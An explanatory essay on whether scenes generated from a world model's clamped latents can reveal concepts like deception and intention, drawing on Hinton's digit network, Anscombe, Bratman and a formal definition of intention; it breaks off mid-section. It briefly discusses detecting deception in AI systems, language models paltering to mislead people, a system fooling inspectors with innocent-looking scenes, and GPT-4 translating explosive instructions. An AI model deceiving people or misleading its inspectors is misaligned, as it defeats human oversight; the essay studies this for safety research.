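# Why generated scenes underdetermine mental-state concepts such as deception and intention

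## Turning a model's internal variables into scenes

A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts what the system will observe and what its actions would lead to. To predict well, the model has to keep track of things that no sensor reports directly, such as the cup behind the box or the mood of the person across the table. Researchers call an internal variable that the model infers rather than observes a latent. One way to find out what a latent stands for is to switch it on and look at the picture or video the model generates. This can work well for shapes and objects. It is much less clear that it can work for facts about minds, such as whether one person is deceiving another, because a picture shows what people do and where, and very different states of mind can lead to the same behaviour.

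Definitions of "world model" vary a good deal. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) starts from the loop between an agent and its environment. The environment is in some state s, which the agent cannot fully observe. When the agent takes an action a, the state changes to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent then receives an observation o with probability O(o | s). The paper defines a world model as an internal model of the hidden state, how it gives rise to observations, and how actions change it.

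Such a model can run in two directions. Going up, it starts from an observation and infers the latents that probably produced it. Going down, it starts from values of the latents and computes what the senses would receive. The names come from diagrams that put the senses at the bottom and the most abstract variables at the top. A full downward run is called a top-down generative pass, and the image, video or sound it produces is a generated scene.

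Not every world model can turn its internal state into images. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of models for robots, treats decoding the state back into observations as optional, since a robot can plan with predicted states without rendering them. The Shanghai team adds that a model may infer a compact state that is good for making decisions and still render it badly. A poor image is therefore only weak evidence that the model's internal state is also poor.

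Clamping a latent means holding it at a chosen value while the rest of the model runs. It is especially natural in predictive coding networks, which borrow from a theory that higher levels of the brain constantly predict the activity of lower ones. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) states that, in principle, any part of such a network can be clamped and the network will fill in the rest. Clamping the visible half of a photograph makes the network complete the other half, and clamping the whole image makes it infer a label. Clamping something at the top and leaving the pixels free produces a scene.

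### The network that drew digits

In the classic demonstration, *A fast learning algorithm for deep belief nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) trained a network on 60,000 labelled images of handwritten digits. The bottom layer holds the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image. Above it are two layers of 500 hidden units, then a top layer of 2,000. Every hidden unit is either on or off. The top layer has two-way connections to the upper layer of 500 and to ten label units, one per digit, so these units together form an associative memory. Below them, the connections used for generating images run only downwards.

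To get a picture of a seven, one turns on the label unit for "7" and keeps it on. The 2,000 top units start in a random pattern.

Next, the memory settles. The network updates all the units on one side of it at once, given the current states on the other side, then does the reverse, and so on back and forth. (Statisticians call this alternating Gibbs sampling.) Each unit i turns on with probability

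p(sᵢ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−bᵢ − Σⱼ sⱼwᵢⱼ))

where bᵢ is the unit's own bias towards being on, sⱼ is 1 or 0 as the connected unit j is on or off, and wᵢⱼ is the learned strength of the connection between them. Chance enters at every update, so the memory never comes to rest. But patterns that fit together under the learned weights come up far more often than patterns that do not, and with the "7" held on, those are the patterns that went with sevens in training. The authors picture the process as rolling into a long ravine in an energy landscape, with different stretches of the ravine corresponding to different ways of writing the digit. It takes a while. On a companion web page, *Explanation of the digit movies*, the network runs for 300 rounds from a random start, and even that is not always enough to find the right ravine. For the samples in the paper it ran for 1,000 rounds between one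 image and the next.

Finally, the model produces an image of a seven in a single downward pass. The states of the upper 500 units determine the probabilities for the 500 units below, and the states of those units determine the probabilities for the pixels.

Hinton and colleagues also ran a version that shows the associative memory as it settles. They fed in random noise, clamped a label, and made a downward pass every 20 rounds to see "what the associative memory has in mind". They meant "mind" literally. On their view, a mental state is the state of a hypothetical external world in which the internal representation would be true perception. If the top layers are in the condition that a certain looped two would put them in, the network's mental state is a world with that two in front of it, and the generated image shows that world. They list among the advantages of generative models that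 one can easily see what a network has learned by generating from it.

This is convincing for digits, for two reasons. Whatever makes a seven a seven is visible in the pixels, so anyone who can read can check the result at a glance. The experimenters also knew the name of the latent before they looked, because they had supplied the labels in training, and the images showed that the network had learned the right shapes for that name. With a large unlabelled model, they would have to work out from the images what an unnamed variable stood for.

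A more recent experiment shows that a clamped label determines only part of a generated picture. In *Bidirectional predictive coding*, Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz (2025) clamped digit labels in a network modelled on the brain and got images close to the average of each class, such as a generic four. When they trained a network with 30 unlabelled units beside the ten label units and set both, it could reproduce fours in particular styles, because the extra units specified which four to draw. A network trained only to predict labels from images classified digits well, but the images it generated had hardly any features of the right class, which shows that a network can use a distinction to classify images without being able to depict it.

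### Unlabelled models and social latents

The method is appealing for AI systems that do not exist yet. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers an artificial general intelligence (AGI) built on the same principles of learning and cognition as the human brain. Its world model would learn from scratch and could grow to millions of unlabeled entries. Engineers who wanted the system to be averse to deceiving people might first have to find the entry or entries that represent deceiving people. Rendering looks like an easy way to search, because engineers could clamp an entry, look at the resulting scene and name the entry after what they saw. They would need no dictionary of what the entries mean, and people are good at reading scenes. Byrnes doubts, however, that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, could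 be enough to ensure safety on its own.

A brain-like system might also have much of the machinery needed to turn its internal variables into scenes. In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) list a generative component, usually one that predicts incoming signals from the top down, among the requirements for a predictive coding network. They trained networks of this kind on natural video. In comparisons with human brain scans, their main version matched or beat two standard vision models in all seven visual regions tested. That makes the architecture a serious candidate for large-scale vision, which earlier predictive coding networks were not. However, the main version learns to tell right predictions from wrong ones and is not trained to reproduce pixels, so an engineer might have to add a decoder to produce an image.

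The difficulty begins with social latents, which are variables that represent, or are thought to represent, facts about minds or relations between people. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) lists opacity, the fact that agents cannot directly observe each other's mental states, first among the features that distinguish social worlds. A generated scene can therefore show a mental state only through what someone does, says or looks like.

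In *MindWorldBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether video generators can turn a described mental state into fitting behaviour. They model behaviour as a chain in which beliefs and desires produce an intention, the intention produces an action, and only the action appears in the video. They gave eleven generators a still image and a text describing what the person in it perceives, believes or wants, but not what the person does. The videos averaged between 3.8 and 4.4 out of 5 for visual quality, but the behaviour fitted the mental state in only 59.5% of cases for the best model and 11.9% for the worst. A frequent error was to have the person act on the truth instead of on what they believed. For example, a man who thinks his things are in a box that is actually empty should open that box, but the generators tended to send him to the full one.

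These generators were given the mental state in words and nobody clamped their latents, so the result is not direct evidence about those latents. It does suggest that current systems are weak at turning a mental state into visible behaviour, which an inspector who relies on scenes needs them to do. In *Imagine, Don't Narrate*, Platnick, Alirezaie and Rahnama found something similar with text, where the models' output lacked information they had internally. In an artificial testbed where the true values of factors such as trust and resistance were known, three small generative models all learned internally how an interaction would develop. When the models wrote out their predictions, 89 to 100% of the signal was gone by five steps ahead. Larger models may do better.

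It is also unclear whether such latents track real people. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) uses "social world model" for the component that predicts how another person will respond to each move a system might make. Jiang and Wang audited 113 works and found only two whose main evaluation compared an explicit forecast with a real person's response to an action chosen by the system or the experimenter. Their sample doesn't cover the whole field, and the lack of a test doesn't show that a model fails. But someone who finds a latent that looks like "trust" usually has no record of it correctly predicting what trusting people do.

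Better generators and more testing could fix most of these problems. But even then, a lie could not be recognized by its shape, as the digit seven can.

### Mara and Tom

Suppose engineers find a latent in a world model that rises whenever the model processes footage of swindlers. They suspect it stands for deception. They clamp it at a high value, and the model generates the following scene.

Several planks of a wooden footbridge are black with rot, and one handrail hangs loose. Mara is standing at the near end. Tom comes up the path, stops, and looks at the planks, then at her. "It's sound," she says. "Go on over." Tom nods and walks onto the bridge, and the clip ends.

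The engineers will probably feel they have their answer. Mara tried the planks that morning, knows they will not hold, and is lying so that Tom will believe her and cross.

But she may be mistaken. Perhaps she last used the bridge years ago, when the wood was good, or a warden told her yesterday that the repairs were done. In either case, she thinks the stains are just damp, and she would stop Tom if she knew the planks were unsafe.

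Mara and Tom could also be rehearsing a play. They have borrowed an old bridge as a set, and the dry ditch a foot below it is just out of frame. Both of them know that the bridge is rotten, and Mara's line and Tom's nod are in the script.

The same clip can fit all of these readings. Her words are false on each of them, but she lies on only one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that a falsehood spoken in role play or by mistake is not a lie.

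The definition of a mental state that Hinton and colleagues gave also applies here. It refers to the world in which the model's representation would be true perception. If the representation includes Mara's purpose, that world contains a woman who means to mislead a man. The definition therefore covers her intention, but the clip contains only what a camera and a microphone could pick up in that world. With a digit, an image captures nearly everything in the corresponding world, so an image of a seven can pass for all that the network represents.

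### Three questions about one clip

Someone who watches the clip and says "that's deception" could be talking about Mara, about the latent, or about the AI system.

Whether Mara is deceiving Tom is a question about a depicted character, much like a question about a character in a film. More footage might help answer it. But Mara has no life outside the model, so if the model's other latents leave her beliefs open, the question may have no answer.

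Knowing what Mara intended would not tell us which concept the latent encodes, because the model uses that latent in thousands of situations, most of which have no bridge in them. Suppose the clip continued and Mara confessed to a friend that she had wanted Tom to fall. The latent could still stand for "someone says something false" or "someone walks into danger on another's word". The clamp would have supplied that event and the rest of the model would have filled in Mara's malice, much as the unlabelled units in the experiment of Oliviers and colleagues filled in the style of a four. A latent that does encode deception might also, on a given run, produce a scene that looks entirely innocent.

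Whether a scene depicts deception is a separate question from whether the system itself is deceiving anyone. A system needs some representation of deception to follow a detective story or to warn a real Tom about a real Mara, so having one doesn't show that the system is deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, which they define as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in someone else in order to accomplish some outcome. They argue that labeling a case this way requires claims about the system's own beliefs and goals, which are hard to establish at best and may have no determinate answer for current language models. They think it is unclear whether even a model instructed to play a deceptive character has any deceptive intent. A world model that generates Mara because an engineer clamped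 a latent is a step further removed, since it depicts a liar but doesn't speak to anyone as her. Conversely, a system that did want to mislead its inspectors could do so with a scene that depicts no deception, such as two people having lunch.

In practice, the three questions are easy to confuse. An engineer sees Mara lie, labels the latent "deception", and connects it to an alarm meant to go off when the system lies to its users. Some weeks later, the alarm goes off because the latent is high after a user has described at length how a landlord cheated her out of a deposit.

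## What it takes to intend something

Suppose Mara knew that the planks would probably break. She may have wanted Tom to fall, or she may have wanted him to fetch a doctor from the far bank and decided that this was worth the risk to him. In both versions she says the same words and means him to believe her. But she intends his fall only in the first version. In the second, she foresees that he may fall and sends him anyway.

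An intention here is a commitment to an end or a means, and this commitment guides further planning. In everyday speech, people often don't distinguish intentions from wishes, predictions and expected side effects.

### One act under many descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In that sense, a positive answer gives the person's reason for acting. If a face at the window makes a man jump and he knocks a cup off the table, he can explain why the cup fell, but he had no reason for knocking it off.

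The question also fails to apply if the person can truly answer "I did not know I was doing that". One action has many true descriptions, and the person may know of only some of them. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay with extracts from the book, includes her example of a man sawing a plank. He is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith. His action is then intentional under the description "sawing a plank" but not under "sawing one of Smith's planks".

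In the same way, when Mara speaks, she makes some sounds, tells Tom that the planks are solid, sends him onto the bridge, and perhaps frightens a heron downstream. The question "Did she do it intentionally?" has no answer until someone says which of these descriptions "it" stands for.

In Anscombe's best-known case, a man pumps poisoned water into a house. By moving his arm he works the pump, fills the cistern and poisons the people inside. If he is in on the plot, he does each of these things with the intention of doing the next. He moves his arm to pump, pumps to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison them. But he might know about the poison and say that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. Anscombe notes that this answer gives no reason for poisoning anyone. She then asks whether people can settle what they intend just by what they say. This is a fair worry, because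 a man who meant to poison the people would have every reason to give the same answer.

She also says that we can often tell with fair certainty what people intend simply by describing what they are doing, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to infer intentions from a scene. Someone who watches a man saw a plank will usually be right that he intends to saw it. But she also holds that when we call an action intentional, we are not mentioning an extra feature that attaches to it at the time. If she is right, the sawing has no such feature for a better camera to record.

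### Wanting, predicting and intending

Anscombe started from action, whereas *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) starts from plans for the future, and is more useful for describing a system that plans. People decide in advance what they will do, and they use these plans to make their later actions fit together and fit with what other people do. Intentions are typically the elements of such plans.

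This role separates intentions from desires, which can conflict without any fault in the person who has them. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish his paper today, even if he knows he can't do both. It would be irrational for him to intend to do both, because the two intentions could not fit into one plan that was consistent with his beliefs.

Anscombe distinguishes an expression of intention from an estimate of the future by the justification, if any, that the speaker gives for it. "Tom is going to fall" is an estimate if Mara justifies it by pointing at the rot. "I'm going to get Tom across" expresses an intention if she justifies it by explaining what she needs from the other side.

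Philosophers disagree about whether intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) mentions, as evidence that it does, that "I intend to do it, but I might not do it" sounds odd. Bratman thinks the requirement is too strong. In his example, he intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows that he tends to go into automatic pilot on his bicycle and may well ride past. He doesn't believe that he will stop, but he still plans to.

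A foreseen side effect is the hardest thing to distinguish from an intended one. Suppose Bratman intends to run a marathon and knows that the race will wear out his sneakers. He doesn't think about how to wear them out or check during the race that they are wearing out. So he doesn't intend to wear them out, although he is certain that he will.

A runner who foresees that he will wear down his shoes, but doesn't intend to, may still wear them down intentionally. Bratman thinks we would say so if, for example, the shoes were a family heirloom and he noticed the damage as he ran. Bratman argues that we use "intentionally" partly to hold people responsible, and people are responsible for many things they foresee but don't intend. Many non-philosophers seem to draw the same line. *Contrastive Intentions* reports a finding by the philosopher Joshua Knobe that people who readily say that someone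 brought about a foreseen effect intentionally mostly avoid saying that the person intended it. The wording therefore matters when asking people to label generated scenes, because "Did she do it intentionally?" and "Did she intend it?" may get different answers about the same clip.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some followers of Anscombe deny that an intention is a separate state of mind. They hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, even if one has barely begun. The usual objection is that people can intend to do things they have taken no step towards, such as reviewing a book they have not yet opened. If that is right, at least some intentions exist before there is any behaviour to film.

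### Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber

In Bratman's most famous example, from his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*), two pilots both want to help win a war by weakening the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children in order to terrorize the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, and he knows that the bombs will also kill the children in the school next to it. He has worried about this a good deal and concluded that destroying the plant is worth it.

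Both pilots knowingly kill children, but Terror Bomber intends to kill them as a means to victory, while Strategic Bomber expects their deaths as a side effect. Philosophers often use the pair to discuss the doctrine of double effect, which says it is sometimes permissible to cause as a side effect a harm that it would be wrong to cause as a means. Bratman says his main interest is the psychology behind the example, not the moral principle.

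He explains the psychological difference through three roles an intention plays, and applies each to the pilots. Di Nucci quotes the main steps in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*.

A person who intends something has to work out how to bring it about. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, including what time of day to attack and what kind of bomb to use. Strategic Bomber has to work out how to destroy the plant, and he makes no effort to ensure that the children die.

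An intention also rules out incompatible plans. Suppose Terror Bomber is thinking of moving some troops, but realizes that the enemy would respond by evacuating the children. The evacuation would defeat his plan, so he has a reason not to move the troops, and Strategic Bomber does not.

Finally, an intention guides the attempt. If Terror Bomber learns in mid-air that the children have moved to another school, he will try to keep track of them and bomb that school instead, while Strategic Bomber will fly on to the plant.

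These roles concern how each pilot treats the children's deaths when he plans, and what he would do if circumstances changed. They don't depend on how the pilots feel, so Terror Bomber might be sick with guilt and Strategic Bomber cheerful.

Di Nucci objects that the example leaves too much open. A reader would naturally assume that the two pilots face the same situation and differ only in their plans. But later in the book Bratman writes that they differ in the options they have. Strategic Bomber might be just as willing to bomb a school if that were his only bombing option. Di Nucci infers that there is no munitions plant in Terror Bomber's world, or at least none that the pilot knows of or has orders to attack. If so, the pilots differ in their circumstances as well as their minds.

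The pilots' beliefs are also unspecified. Di Nucci considers whether each pilot believes that killing the children would weaken the enemy, and whether each believes that destroying the munitions would. That gives sixteen combinations, and he sets aside twelve in which at least one pilot would be acting irrationally. The pilots share the same beliefs in only one of the remaining four, where both think that either would weaken the enemy. But he asks where the difference in their intentions would then come from, since they have the same goal and the same beliefs about how to reach it. In the other three combinations their beliefs differ, and Strategic Bomber might have done exactly what Terror Bomber did if he had shared Terror Bomber's beliefs.

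Di Nucci's points have some force against the moral doctrine, which is his target, but less against the psychology. He accepts that the three roles hold for Terror Bomber and not for Strategic Bomber, however one fills in the missing details. A person's intentions may well depend on the options and beliefs they happen to have, but the intentions are still theirs. Di Nucci's objection does show that the original pair can't be used to test what a scene can reveal, because if one pilot flies over a munitions plant and the other doesn't, anyone can tell the films apart by the buildings.

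### Two pilots, one film

The comparison needs two pilots in the same place, and *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan, 2009) describes nearly that. Both pilots make the same physical movements, hit the same military facility, destroy the children's hospital beside it and win the same war. One wants to destroy the facility. The other bombs it only because that is the best way to make an explosion large enough to demolish the hospital.

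The case can be adapted to use Bratman's buildings, a munitions factory beside a school. Two pilots can each either attack the factory or turn back. Both know that blowing up the factory will also destroy the school and kill the children. The strategic pilot believes that losing the factory will cripple the enemy and that the children's deaths will achieve nothing. The terror pilot believes that the factory makes shells for guns the enemy no longer uses, and that only terror will end the war. Both take off at ten, fly the same route, release their bombs at the same second and fly home, so the films of the two raids match frame for frame.

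The terror pilot chose the hour because the children would be in class, while the strategic pilot chose it because the cloud would have cleared. If the school had closed for a holiday, the terror pilot would have put off the raid and the strategic pilot would have been relieved. The school was open that day, so neither pilot changed plans.

### Would he still attack if it were going to happen anyway?

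If a person's intention shows in how they would adjust a plan, it should be possible to define intention by those adjustments. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) does this for AI systems as well as people. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer have a reason to water them, so she intends to make them grow.

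The formal version uses a structural causal influence model, which is a diagram of an agent's decision, the events that depend on it or on chance, and the utilities that the agent receives, together with functions that fix how each thing depends on the others. For a definition of intention, the model represents the world as the agent believes it to be. A policy is a rule for what to do given what the agent knows, and a setting is one way in which all the chance factors could turn out. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables O in setting e if three conditions hold:

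1. There is a set of variables **Y** that contains O. Each variable in **Y** comes with a set of settings, and e is among the settings for every variable in O.
2. Among the policies that the agent could have followed instead, there is a policy π̂ such that

E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU_(**Y**_π|W)]

3. No smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies condition 2.

The left side of the inequality is the total utility the agent expects from its actual policy, π. The right side is the total utility it would expect from the alternative policy if, in the chosen settings W, the variables in **Y** still came out as they do under π. Everything that depends on those variables changes with them.

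For example, suppose that each of the two pilots assigns a value of −1 to the danger of flying the attack and −4 to the children's deaths. The strategic pilot values the loss of the factory at 10, and the terror pilot values the terror that follows the destruction of the school at 10. Nothing in the example depends on chance, so the settings can be ignored, and the only alternative policy is to turn back.

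| What the pilot does and what happens anyway | Strategic pilot | Terror pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 | 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 |
| Turns back, and both buildings stand | 0 | 0 |
| Turns back, but the factory blows up anyway and takes the school with it | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Turns back, but the school is destroyed anyway and the factory stands | −4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

An outcome passes the test if guaranteeing it makes turning back worth at least 5, the value of the attack. Blowing up the factory passes for both pilots, because turning back would then be worth 6. The strategic pilot wants the factory gone, and the terror pilot needs its explosion as a means. Destroying the school passes only for the terror pilot. If an earthquake were about to destroy the school but leave the factory standing, he would be better off turning back, while the strategic pilot would still have his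 reason to attack.

The third condition excludes the side effect. If both buildings were certain to be destroyed, turning back would be worth 6 to the strategic pilot, so the pair of outcomes satisfies the inequality, but so does the destruction of the factory alone. Destroying the school adds nothing to the explanation of why he attacks, so he does not intend it.

The two columns are identical until the last row. The pilots make the same choice, expect the same utility from it and are equally sorry about the children.

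Mara's case works the same way. If the doctor were already on the way, a Mara who only wanted help would call Tom back from the bridge, while one who wanted him hurt would let him walk on.

Ward and colleagues show that the definition handles many standard examples well. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway. He did intend to get the insurance money, because he would drop the plan if he were certain to get it anyway. A robot surgeon performs a risky operation and the patient dies. The robot caused the death but didn't intend it, because it was trying to prevent it, and withholding surgery would not be just as good if the death were guaranteed. Louis sets out to murder his uncle, loses control of the car from nerves and kills a pedestrian, who turns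 out to be the uncle. He didn't intend to kill the man he ran over, because in his model of the world the pedestrian was somebody else.

They also prove that an agent can intentionally cause only what it believes it can affect. This was not true under an earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Under that definition, a video recommender rewarded whenever the app is playing could intend the viewer to fall asleep with the app on, even if its recommendations had no effect on whether the viewer did so.

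### Where the criterion is contested

Ward and colleagues deliberately leave out what lawyers call indirect or oblique intent, which includes side effects that a person regards as almost certain. Someone who blows up a plane in flight to collect the insurance on it may have no use for the passengers' deaths, but still intends them in this wider sense. Courts have good reasons to care about such effects, and so did the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who proposed counting as intended every consequence that a person foresees as certain or probable. His rule may be sensible for assigning blame, but it treats the two pilots as the same, and a planner has to track the difference between them because it determines what each will do when the school closes for a holiday. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* describes the narrower notion much as Ward and colleagues do: an intended effect is part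 of the reason for acting, and if it fails to occur, the action has at least partly failed.

Di Nucci's case, in which the pilots share all their beliefs, raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose both pilots think that losing either building would be enough to weaken the enemy, and value that at 10. One has built his plan around the factory and the other around the school. The attack is again worth 5 to each of them. If the school were destroyed anyway, the enemy would be weakened and turning back would be worth 6. Under the definition, both pilots therefore intend to destroy the school. Yet the pilot who planned around the factory has never considered how to kill the children, and he would not follow them if they moved. He would turn back if he heard that an earthquake had destroyed the school, but only because it had made his raid unnecessary.

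The definition works from an agent's causal beliefs, its utilities and the policies open to it, and Bratman argues that these are not enough. People sometimes choose one of several equally attractive options, and the choice then shapes their further planning, although nothing in their desires or beliefs favoured it. If he is right, an intention can depend on a commitment that is not part of the agent's preferences. Anyone who wants to know whether the first pilot intends to destroy the school should look at his planning as well as at what would make him turn back.

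The verdict can also depend on how the damage happens. Take a third pilot, who values the destruction of the factory at 10 and the destruction of the school at 6. His only objection to the attack is the danger, which reduces its value to him from 16 to 15. Suppose the factory's explosion is what destroys the school. Guaranteeing the factory's destruction then guarantees the school's too, which makes turning back worth 16. The factory alone is enough to make him turn back, so he does not intend to destroy the school. Now suppose the bombs hit the two buildings separately. Turning back is worth only 10 if the factory's destruction is guaranteed and only 6 if the school's is. He would turn back only if both were guaranteed, so he intends to destroy both. His wishes are the same in the two cases, and in either he would have attacked for the factory alone. It seems odd that the path of the blast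 should determine whether he intends the children's deaths or merely welcomes them.

Philosophers have long argued about how finely to divide up an outcome. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for “Closeness”*, recounts Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that a terror bomber doesn't need civilians to die, only to look dead for long enough to demoralize the enemy. Delaney replies that this bomber has chosen to produce the appearance of death by killing people, so the killing is still one of his means. Ward and colleagues' criterion gives the same result, since guaranteeing the deaths would guarantee the terror.

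Delaney then takes up a harder case from Mark Johnston. The enemy's leaders sit in a fortress with screens that show only whether nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets, and they will surrender if they see that this has happened. The deaths do nothing to bring about the surrender. If the civilians were certain to die in some other way, the screens would stay blank and the attackers would still have to drop their bombs. So by the criterion, the attackers do not intend to kill anyone, which is very hard to believe of people who set off nuclear weapons over a town.

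Delaney answers that some effects are too close to the chosen means for an agent to intend one without the other. He admits that he knows of no precise standard for "too close", and a pair of scenes would not supply one. Engineers would have to decide whether "intends to kill" applies to Johnston's attackers before giving a latent that label.

The last difficulty is practical, because the definition refers to what the agent believes and values, and nobody can look this up for most AI systems. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version that uses only behaviour. An observer guarantees the outcome in the agent's actual environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent does what is best for it under every such change to its environment and switches policy only when it gains from switching.

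One example is an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally sits at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it carried on towards the right-hand end. Getting the coin had therefore not been a sufficient reason for its behaviour, even though the original runs looked like a hunt for coins. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course when researchers put the coin in front of it.

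The same method could give a misleading result for GPT-4, a language model from 2023. At a user's request, the model translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the method implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped helping once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, or that the new wording made it weigh harmlessness more heavily against helpfulness. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. Engineers with access to a planner's latents might be able to make a cleaner change, but they would still have to check that they had not also altered the system's knowledge or goals.

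## Deception, honest error and play in the same scene

Mara deceives Tom if she knows about the rot and intends him to think the planks are sound, whether she wants him to fall or only foresees it. The engineers who want to call their latent "deception" therefore need a definition that covers what the speaker believes, what she wants the hearer to believe, and how they both understand the exchange.

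### Lying and deceiving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) covers seventeen definitions of lying and seven of deception. On the traditional definition, lying means telling another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. Deceiving means intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

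A lie can fail to deceive. In a short story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade is there, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving them about where he is. Mara, too, would have lied without deceiving Tom if he had laughed and turned back.

A person can also deceive without lying. Mary went on a date last night with her former boyfriend Valentino. When her current boyfriend asks whether she has seen Valentino this week, she answers that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true. Philosophers call this a palter. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models did the same, using careful phrasing to change how people would interpret legislation while staying literally accurate.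 Mara could palter by telling Tom "I've crossed it myself" if she last crossed it ten years ago.

Philosophers disagree about whether every liar intends to deceive. Suppose a student tells the dean that he didn't cheat. He knows that the dean knows he did, but also that the dean never punishes anyone who doesn't confess. Thomas Carson counts this as a lie because the student vouches for something he believes to be false. On the traditional definition it is not a lie, since the student doesn't expect or want the dean to believe him. If Carson is right, a latent that encodes lying should be active for the student but not for Mary, and a latent that encodes deceiving should be active for Mary but not for the student.

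In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael convinces Gertrude that a bridge is safe, though he has no idea what condition it is in, and it turns out to be dangerous. The traditional definition of deception excludes Michael because he didn't believe that the bridge was unsafe. Carson proposes a wider definition, on which it is enough that the deceiver does not believe what he gets the other person to believe. That seems right, so "deception" here means intentionally bringing someone to believe what one does not believe to be true.

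A person makes an honest error when they tell someone something false that they believe. If Steffi wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, he ends up with a false belief, but she has done nothing dishonest. Some philosophers would still say she deceived him, because they think deception can be unintentional. Many others would say only that she misled him. The engineers have to choose between these usages before they label any scenes. Under the first usage, Mara deceives Tom even if a warden assured her yesterday that the repairs were done.

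### A nip that is not a bite

Actors, novelists and people telling jokes say many things they believe to be false, but they normally don't want anyone to believe what they say. That explains why they are not lying, but not how the audience knows they aren't.

In January 1952, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson went to the San Francisco zoo to look for evidence that animals recognize their own signals as signals (*Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, 1972). He saw two young monkeys play-fighting, with movements similar to those of combat but not the same. It was obvious to him, and apparently to the monkeys, that they weren't really fighting. He concluded that they must be exchanging some signal that means "this is play". A playful nip stands for a bite, but not for the attack that a real bite would signal.

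Bateson distinguishes the involuntary signs of a mood, actions that imitate those signs, and signals that let the other animal tell which is which. Nachmanovitch (2009), in *This is Play*, gives the example of a dog that runs up and puts its teeth on your arm while wagging its tail. The teeth alone would be alarming, but the wagging tail shows that the dog is playing. He also describes an experiment by the neurologist Katherine Rankin, who showed people pairs of video clips of a couple discussing a visit from the wife's relatives. The actors spoke the same words in both clips, but the husband was pleased in one and rolled his eyes and groaned in the other. Patients with damage to certain areas of the right brain could not detect the sarcasm.

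The signal that separates earnest from play is often visible or audible, which helps observers infer mental states from a scene. If Mara had winked, the engineers would have had evidence that she was playing. But people can also agree in advance that they are playing, and the scene itself may then contain no signal. Mara and Tom agreed to play when they picked up their scripts, and an actor who winked during the scene would spoil it.

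The signals are also unreliable when they appear. Bateson mentions a peace-making ceremony in the Andaman Islands in which each side is allowed to strike the other. Sometimes people take the ritual blows for real ones, and the ceremony becomes a battle. In other cases, such as hazing, the participants are meant to be unsure whether it is play. A confidence trickster can also fake the signals. Even a script in Mara's hand would not prove her innocent, since she might have told Tom that the ditch is a foot deep when it is a ravine.

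### The three readings compared

| | Deception | Honest error | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Mara believe the planks are sound? | No | Yes | No |
| Does she want Tom to believe they are sound? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How do they understand her words? | Tom thinks she means them, and she relies on this | Both think she means them | Both know they are lines in a script |
| What does Tom believe about the planks? | They are sound | They are sound | They are rotten |
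| What does the clip show? | Black planks, a loose handrail, "It's sound. Go on over", a nod, Tom walking onto the bridge | The same | The same |

Honest error differs from the other two readings in what Mara believes, and play differs in what she wants Tom to believe. Neither difference alone is enough to identify deception. A latent that encodes "the speaker believes the opposite of what she says" would be high for both the liar and the actress, and one that encodes "the speaker wants to be believed" would be high for both the liar and the woman who trusted the warden.

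In a fourth combination, Mara believes that the planks are sound but doesn't want Tom to believe it, so she tries a double bluff. Perhaps she wants to keep him on her side of the river, knows that he distrusts her, and expects him to conclude from "It's sound" that it isn't. Instead, he believes her and crosses. The same clip would then show a failed attempt to deceive, made with a sentence that Mara believes but that happens to be false.

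### A definition that leaves out beliefs

Whether AI systems have beliefs is controversial, so *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines an incentive to deceive only by how one player's behaviour affects another's.

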